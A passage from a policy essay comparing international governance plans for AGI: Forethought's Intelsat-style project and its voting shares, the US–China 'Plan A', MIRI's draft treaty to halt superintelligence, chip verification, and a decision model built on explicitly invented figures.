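These are the plan's most original safeguards, but they would be hard to maintain. Kill switches in Texas would have to keep working after Americans had controlled the building for years, and they could not destroy a copy that someone had already taken out. It is also unclear whether one founder could use them alone. If so, New Zealand could stop the project. If several had to agree, the United States could try to win over enough of them to prevent it. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept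 the switches, and suggests that each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

### Who would control the votes?

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The treaty reserves 10% for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. Other members could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies that bought shares would get no votes.

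Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could carry them alone. Major decisions, which need two-thirds, include which company builds AGI, what limits to place on the AI's values, when to release a model, who is in good standing, and any change to the treaty. The United States could block any of these, since everyone else together has only 48%. If all shares were voted, it could not pass them alone, but it and all the other founders together would have 67%, just over two-thirds. If even one of the other founders dissented, the rest would almost certainly need votes from newer members.

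But some shares may have no vote. The 23% will have no vote until somebody buys it, and will still have none if the buyers are companies. The draft also leaves unclear whether countries in good standing can vote without joining. The United States holds 52 of the 100 shares, so it has two-thirds of the vote by itself whenever 78 or fewer shares vote.

| Shares that vote | Total | US share of the vote | US and all other founders | Extra shares the US needs for two-thirds |
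|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% | 14.7 |
| All except those reserved for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% | 8 |
| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% | None |
| Founders' only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% | None |

American control would therefore be greatest at the start, before other countries had bought shares. That is also when the project would choose its company and perhaps the AI's values. If companies later bought all 23 shares, the United States would keep that control permanently.

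The main text of the proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others. The draft treaty omits this rule, although it matters more than the voting percentages. Another solution would be to require two-thirds of all 100 shares, rather than two-thirds of those cast. But if only the founders had votes, almost any one of them could then block a major decision, and the project might become as slow as a league that needs unanimity.

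The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to limit other countries' influence to a few decisions, which Forethought says makes the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic. The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips. Forethought suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate. Together they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or start their own project. Such threats look unlikely today, but governments might take much larger risks if they thought another country was about to gain control of AGI.

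The founding rules would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that people are poorly placed to design a government for a world with AGI, and would do better after more thought and with AI's help.

The deadline for agreeing on new rules may come too late. If the project built AGI in 2030, the deadline would be 2035, and in those five years the interim board could decide how to use a technology that might give it power over everyone else. The United States could also veto the new rules, since changing the treaty is a major decision. It gave up its majority in the original Intelsat when its bargaining power was falling, but AGI might increase that power every year. The draft doesn't say what happens if the talks fail.

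### Why only democracies?

Forethought thinks there is a serious possibility that the first AGI project will turn into a world government. If AGI quickly designed much better AI, its owners might be able to disarm other countries or stop them from building AGI. Whoever governed the project would then govern the world in practice, even if no one had planned it. The project would gain its power from its technology, unlike the common institutions in Haas's account of spillover, which gain powers as governments hand them over.

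It is important to involve several governments, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Forethought gives three arguments for choosing democracies instead of including every country. First, the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power to a global body. Second, replacing a single ruler with hundreds of millions of voters would add much more diversity of moral views than going on to include all eight billion people. Third, in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part.

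The argument about feasibility is the strongest. The one about numbers relies on multiples of ten, so going from one person to a hundred million looks like eight steps and going from hundreds of millions to eight billion looks like only one, even though that last step adds most of humanity. The nine founders have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. If every country were in good standing, India would receive about 0.9% of the shares from the reserve, half the average for one of the eight smaller founders. Orwell's complaint about Streit's union applies here too, and Forethought openly calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world.

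The most serious objection is that the project is less likely to include China than one led by the UN would be. Forethought admits this, and that it "could lead to racing or conflict". A government that expects a rival project to become a world government has an unusually strong reason to steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack the data centres. Benefits and promises are meant to prevent this, but as the earlier calculation about cheating showed, a promise cannot bind a state that would lose nothing by breaking it. A project with a decisive lead might be in that position.

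Outsiders would need protection that still worked after the project succeeded. Chinese inspectors in the data centres, or a Chinese seat on the board with a vote on military uses, might provide some. But Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power, and the US government would probably refuse. The author favours an international project only tentatively, and Forethought published the series as unfinished work that it does not plan to continue.

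### Shareholders and middle powers

In "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI" (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed giving outsiders a stake in AGI without creating a new international body. One or more companies would build AGI while selling shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. Better company rules and protection against seizure would make the shares safer, and the host government would regulate the work. Governments could add international agreements when possible.

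Bostrom thinks the model is very imperfect but more practical than the alternatives if AGI is close, because stock markets and company law already exist. A Chinese or Brazilian pension fund that owned part of an American laboratory would gain from its success. That could make the laboratory's lead less alarming to people who own shares, but not to others.

Money is a poor substitute for control, however. Most of the world's people own few shares or none. Foreign investors could also lose their stake just when they needed it most, because the host government would have more reason to seize the company as AGI's military potential grew. Forethought also warns that company boards are not designed to govern political power, and that a chief executive with AGI might ignore the board and the shareholders. Wide ownership could make an arrangement between governments more acceptable to outsiders,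 but it cannot replace one.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025, proposes that mid-sized economies that cannot compete alone build frontier AI in a partnership of their own. It puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, and expects US companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, compared with nearly $100 billion in China. An article on the OECD's AI website argues that the computers for such a partnership are already on the way. Europe plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each, but it is unclear whether countries will use such machines together or separately.

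Such a partnership would still depend on countries outside it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules cover some foreign equipment made with American technology, so Washington could restrict the partnership's supplies. Joint projects are also often slow, and delay is expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, though it also argues that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

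If the partnership did catch up, it would add another competitor to the race. It might be most valuable as a bargaining tool. Forethought's plan depends on other democracies having something to offer or withhold, and a working joint laboratory would make their threat to proceed on their own much more credible.

### Plan A: a deal between the United States and China

None of these arrangements requires China's agreement, but a deal with China is central to "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for its 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, released in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story of a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, and intends it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay "gives society more time to prepare".

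Under Plan A, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and find the existing ones, then move them to data centres that both could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce dangerously powerful AI. Companies would publish nearly everything about their research except the finished models, so their rivals would catch up and have less reason to race.

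In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described constant contact between hundreds of officials on each side, like the wartime cooperation between Washington and Moscow. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did, with no global regulator. Every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain would eventually join, although Astral Codex Ten describes most of them as observers with little or no real vote.

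In the mid-2030s, the members would pause development once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. If that succeeded, they would let trustworthy AI systems guard against coups and nuclear attacks from about 2040, and then allow superintelligence. If it failed, the pause could continue. The team estimates a 5–20% chance that anything like Plan A will happen.

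*AI 2040* predicts that China would agree to a deal because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced agreement that kept the two countries level. The pseudonymous critic 1a3orn doubts this in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, because the American lead is only about eight months and China leads in robots, batteries and electricity. A co-author of *AI 2040* replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want the deal. Each country is therefore most willing to agree when the other is least willing, which makes the right moment hard to find, though both might agree if neither knew which was ahead.

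### How would the two sides settle a dispute?

1a3orn mainly objects that the plan has detailed rules for watching and destroying computers but none for making joint decisions. In one episode, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by telephone until China gives in. 1a3orn points out that agreements normally exist to replace such bargaining with a procedure, and asks whether the plan is to have a regular Cuban Missile Crisis. An author answered that even without a procedure the deal would improve on the present situation, and that the team would welcome a better one.

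The objection is strong, and close to Hamilton's. He thought a union that could not use courts would have to use armies, and Plan A's final penalty is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side's data centres would be where the other could destroy them, with American ones in countries such as Mongolia and Chinese ones in countries such as Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the other.

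In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson explains why so much depends on this threat. The deal holds back AI software but lets the number of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. At that rate, an improvement that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040.

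Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to fire first, but here the victim of cheating has to destroy the other side's computers and accept the loss of its own. By 2040, losing those computers could mean losing most of the modern economy. A cheater might also have copied its new AI elsewhere before the attack.

Davidson's figures also suggest that the threat would work better against China than against the United States. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. After mutual destruction, each would have only its stored chips, and the United States would have ten times as many as China. China would therefore weaken its relative position by retaliating against American cheating, while the United States would gain from retaliating against Chinese cheating and might even be tempted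 to act on a doubtful alarm. Davidson would prefer to limit chips and let software advance slowly, which would leave less to fear from a collapse, but he still thinks the basic logic of Plan A is sound.

The policy researcher Séb Krier, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, argued that Plan A's controls would give governments the tools for deep repression. The AI Futures Project replied that governments can already look inside data centres if they want to, and that Plan A would let the public and other countries see too. That is a fair answer about research, but it is less convincing about private use, because inspectors could read most of what people and companies asked their AI systems to do.

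In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A treats other states as passive. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could demand something in return for their part in the chip supply, and Canada and Mongolia might not want to host targets. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would make four of these six countries founders, while Plan A would make them observers. Plan A thus gives priority to including the main rival over the allies, and Intelsat for AGI does the opposite.

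### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants governments to stop work toward it. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create a coalition led by the United States and China. People could keep using today's AI, but members would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. Because the members do not trust each other, they would track AI chips and check how the chips were used.

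The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is a thousandth of the level at which Forethought's project would require approval, and perhaps a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until development could continue safely. Members could take action against any state that tried to build superintelligence, including one that had never signed, and could use force as a last resort. Punishing a nuclear power could mean war, a difficulty that Baruch's plan also had in 1946.

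MIRI bases its case on the belief that nobody knows how to control superintelligence and that the first failure could kill everyone. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, praised Plan A as a vision but doubts that it would work as written. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a survey by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Soares expects people and AI systems working together on safety to reach wrong answers, but thinks the attempt might at least produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut the work down.

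A ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on data centres. Inspectors can find a building that uses as much electricity as a city, but they can't easily detect a scientist working out a dangerous idea on paper. *Plan A by AI 2040* reviews the AI Futures Project's plan, which also describes a near-total shutdown. The review argues that even a tenfold slowdown would take massive and intrusive surveillance, because the line between permitted and forbidden research would be blurred. Each government would have to enforce the ban against its own scientists, and its rival could never be certain that it had.

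A halt might also have to last a long time. Astral Codex Ten warns that agreements between rivals tend to break down, and cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States soon left. Friedman reports that Plan A's own analysis gives it about a 48% chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years, or roughly 6% a year. If the same rate applied to MIRI's treaty, a 25-year halt would have about a one in five chance of surviving intact. But a collapse would be less dangerous than under Plan A if the members had stopped adding computing power.

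## How should an intermediate arrangement for a transformative technology be judged?

Ranking these plans by how federal they are would not show which is best. Plan A has no common government at all, yet it would hold AI back far more than Forethought's project, with its board and weighted votes. It is more useful to ask what an arrangement has to be able to do. The history of leagues and partial unions suggests seven tests:

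- Does it cover every state able to build the technology? If one accident could harm everyone, the weakest rule anywhere sets the danger.
- Can it detect breaches in time? A promise is safe only if the others can respond before the cheater gains a lasting advantage.
- Can it act against its strongest member? The League of Nations stopped Greece but not Japan or Italy.
- What do outsiders gain or fear? The answer helps decide whether they join, stay neutral or arm.
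- Can it gain powers by a set procedure? Founders cannot foresee what a new technology will require, and single states twice blocked the import duty that the American confederation needed.
- Can members undo it if someone captures it? A body strong enough to control the technology is also worth seizing.
- Can governments set it up soon enough? A good treaty is little use if the dangerous system already exists.

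An arrangement that fails on coverage, detection or timing will not control the technology. The other four tests mostly concern whether people can tolerate that control and whether it will last.

### Which states could build it?

An arrangement's coverage depends on whether it includes those who can build the technology, not on how many countries sign. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements, and rates the UN's highest for breadth and the Western ones low to middling. But for frontier AI in 2026, an agreement between the United States and China would cover more of the danger than one among 150 other countries.

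A new competitor would also need advanced chips, which come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Starting from nothing is therefore hard, but it will become easier as better methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires. An arrangement that covers every capable state today therefore needs a way to admit states that become capable later.

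### What could inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: monitoring known chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible now, partly because inspectors could in the worst case cut the power to a monitored site or halt chip production. Finding hidden chips is the weak point. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Plan A relies on an estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of all chips, which would still leave about 300,000 missing.

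The table shows what a hidden site could do with these chips, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Each is assumed to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. The last two columns use MIRI's limit on training runs and the much higher level at which Forethought's project would require approval.

| Hidden chips | How easily inspectors could find the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
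|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, though not impossible | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | Satellites can usually see its large cooling plant | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 100 | It fits in a 12-metre container | 9½ months | Nearly 800 years |

A low limit is therefore much easier to break in secret, but a cheater gains less by breaking it, since MIRI's limit is well below GPT-4's level. A high limit is easier to police but leaves less margin for error. Better methods would make either limit less effective. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then two years from now 10,000 hidden chips could do in under a year what would take them eight years today.

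Inspectors would also struggle to tell what a known data centre was doing. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research, existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government, and such a government might also submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a workable scheme that needs purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. Neither side would want to rely on a processor that the other had made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to avoid this problem by recording what goes into and out of a cluster, although inspectors would still need other tools to judge whether the recorded work was legal.

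Limits on research are harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test ideas and that few people can advance the frontier. Inspectors could therefore monitor the chips and interview the experts. The paper adds that AI will probably automate much of the work. Inspectors would then have fewer people to interview and would depend even more on finding every chip.

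### How much warning is enough?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the leader stops while the follower secretly continues, the follower takes twelve months to catch up rather than six, because four-fifths of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader therefore has a twelve-month response window in which to discover the breach and restart.

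The window shrinks even if both countries obey. Gan assumes that the supply of computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that broke the pause later would advance faster. After one year the window is 8.6 months, and after two years it is 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to uncover a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. In Gan's example, which uses invented payoffs, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if the other side catches it in time. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q, which falls below 2.5 once q passes 32%. But at that level, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Gan's formula implies that reducing this to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring,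 which is more than four times as much as either country in the example would choose. A 32% chance of catching cheaters may be enough for an ordinary arms treaty, but it is weak protection when a reckless government could cause a disaster by cheating successfully once.

As the window shrinks, both countries have to pay for more monitoring. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would stay worthwhile for 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, there would be no agreement at all. Plan A's pause would last five years, longer than either period. The exact figures mean little, but the growing need for monitoring is a good reason to limit new chips as well as training, as Davidson proposed.

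### Restraining the leader without freezing the rules

Votes restrain a strong member only if the other members can act when it ignores the result. The allies' threat to withhold chipmaking equipment would work slowly, because withholding it stops the production of new chips while existing data centres keep running. The threat would be useful while the United States was still building up its computing power, but it would do almost nothing in the week after the country had trained a model that gave it a decisive advantage. A sceptical government should therefore ask what the other members could do within days of a breach, without the leading member's help. Outsiders who fear conquest need safeguards that work as quickly, though a share of the profits may satisfy countries that mainly want to grow richer.

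A procedure for growth needs a rule for who gets votes as the union changes. Forethought recommends fixed voting weights, because after AGI a country might otherwise gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. It concedes that fixed weights could become badly disproportionate. Scheduled reviews would help if a qualified majority could change the weights without the leader's consent.

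Kill switches help against capture, but a switch that any member could use would let one hostile or careless government end the controls. A reasonable compromise would let a large majority of members stop the project's computers and dismiss its officers, while inspections of everyone's chips continued. The members would also need to practise this, because an untested emergency switch should not be trusted.

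### Is there time?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on mainly software tasks double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If this trend continued through two years of treaty negotiations, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold, to well over a year of full-time work.

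AI is also speeding up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

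Progress may be somewhat slower than this. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards the new evidence as a strong reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect it to set off runaway progress, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Inspectors from a rival country can expect more resistance, since Anthropic withheld this much from the public even after inviting evaluators in.

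Even on a forecast several years slower, there would be little time for any arrangement that needs a new constitution, since the quickest earlier change from league to federation took eight years. The United States and China have moved faster. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington had tightened its chip controls, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi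 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). These talks could produce a first agreement within a year, but nothing agreed so far would slow down an AI laboratory.

### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose a group of states must choose between a deep union that begins without one major power and a weak agreement that includes everyone. All the numbers here are invented. The risk of disaster is 2% under a deep agreement that the excluded power accepts, 8% under the weak universal agreement, and 12% in a race between blocs. If the excluded power accepts with probability p, and a race follows if it refuses, the risk of the partial union in percentage points is

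2p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 10p.

This is below 8 only if p is above 40%.

The universal agreement may also fail. If governments have only an even chance of concluding it, and a race follows otherwise, its risk is 10% and the threshold for the partial union falls to 20%. In general, let D, W and R be the risks of the deep agreement, the weak one and the race, and let u be the chance of concluding the weak one. The partial union is better if

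p > u(R − W)/(R − D).

| Change to the figures | Threshold if the universal agreement is certain | Threshold if it has an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| Weak agreement has a 5% risk | 70% | 35% |
| Weak agreement has an 11% risk | 10% | 5% |
| Deep agreement has a 5% risk | 57% | 29% |
| Race has a 16% risk if it follows a refused partial union | 57% | 43% |
| Deep agreement and race each add a 3% risk of tyranny | 70% | 35% |

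The overall level of danger hardly matters, since doubling all three risks leaves the threshold unchanged. The threshold depends most on how much good the weak agreement does. Changing that agreement's risk by three points in either direction moves the first threshold between 10% and 70%. People who favour a partial union therefore usually think a universal league would be almost worthless, while their opponents usually think it would achieve a good deal. The risk of rival blocs also matters. The second threshold more than doubles, from 20% to 43%, if a power that the founders had excluded would race harder than one that had merely failed to reach a deal.

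The calculation also assumes that governments get only one attempt. If they could still found a partial union, with the same chance of acceptance, after failing to reach a universal agreement, they should try for the universal agreement first whenever p is below 40%, however likely it is to fail. If instead the excluded power's refusal of a partial union left the chance of negotiating a universal agreement unchanged, starting with the partial union would be better at any p above zero. Neither case is quite realistic, because failed attempts use up time and trust. Einstein's rule that the founders must first make every sincere effort to include the Soviet Union makes most sense when there is time for two attempts.

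The original sum leaves out tyranny. A deep agreement might end with one government or a few officials in control of everyone else, and so might a race, if the winner used its lead to dominate the world. In the last row of the table, a deep agreement and a race each carry a 3% chance of lasting tyranny, a weak agreement carries none, and tyranny is counted as being as bad as disaster. If it were counted as half as bad, it would add 1.5 points instead of 3, and the thresholds would be 55% and 28%. Safeguards against capture are therefore worth having even if they make a union slower, unless they delay it so long that a race begins first.

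### Four arrangements compared

| Test | Universal league | Closed union of democracies | Open partial union with scheduled growth | Agreement between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every capable state | Yes, if the great powers sign | No, because China is outside | Only once China joins | Almost, for now |
| Detects breaches in time | Only if each government admits inspectors | Among members; elsewhere by satellite and spying | Better as outsiders accept inspection | Possible, if both open their data centres |
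| Acts against its strongest member | No | Only if the allies hold some of the controls | Only if the allies hold some of the controls | Only through the other's retaliation |
| What outsiders gain or fear | Nobody is outside | Loss of trade, and domination | Benefits and a way in, but perhaps domination first | More safety, but no say |
| Gains powers by a set procedure | Rarely, since great powers can block changes | Yes, if a majority can amend the rules | Yes, by design | No, both must agree each time |
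| Members can undo it | Easily | With difficulty once it has AGI | With difficulty, unless members share the controls | Easily, perhaps too easily |
| Ready soon enough | A forum is, but strong rules are not | Perhaps, among close allies | Its first stage, perhaps | The best chance |

A universal league has the strongest claim to speak for everyone, and it gives nobody a reason to form a rival group. Forethought accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate than the one it proposes, but thinks the UN project would be more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. A league would be the right choice if the danger grew slowly, breaches were easy to see and each did limited harm. It would also become more attractive if dozens of countries could build dangerous AI, because no small group could then control the technology.

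The best argument for a closed union of democracies is that its members could trust each other with secrets and agree on rules quickly, without an opponent obstructing them. They also control much of the chip supply. Such a union would be the right choice if outsiders could not catch up while the danger lasted and if the allies could restrain the United States. The first condition looks doubtful at present. The best Chinese models are only months behind, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an advanced model, and perhaps the model itself.

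An open partial union could begin with willing states, make binding rules early and still give the excluded power a reason to join. Its founding treaty would need to set dates for admitting outside inspectors, giving newcomers votes and reviewing the leader's privileges. China's government would also have to be able to accept the treaty's terms without losing power, which rules out free elections as a condition of entry. Such a union would be the right choice if China's chance of joining were above the threshold in the calculation and there were several years to carry out the schedule. If the leader's advantage were growing, the other members would need a way to make the leader keep to the dates.

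An agreement between the United States and China needs only two signatures and covers the two countries that matter most today. Each could impose rules on its own companies, inspect the other and respond to cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President Vance, who doubted whether a pause would be mutual and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Verification is meant to address that doubt. A narrow agreement would be the right choice if AI that can replace human researchers is a year or two away, since nothing broader is likely to be ready by then. It would stop being enough once a third country, or a hidden site with a few thousand chips, could produce a dangerous model, because the two powers could then fail to prevent a disaster even if both complied fully.
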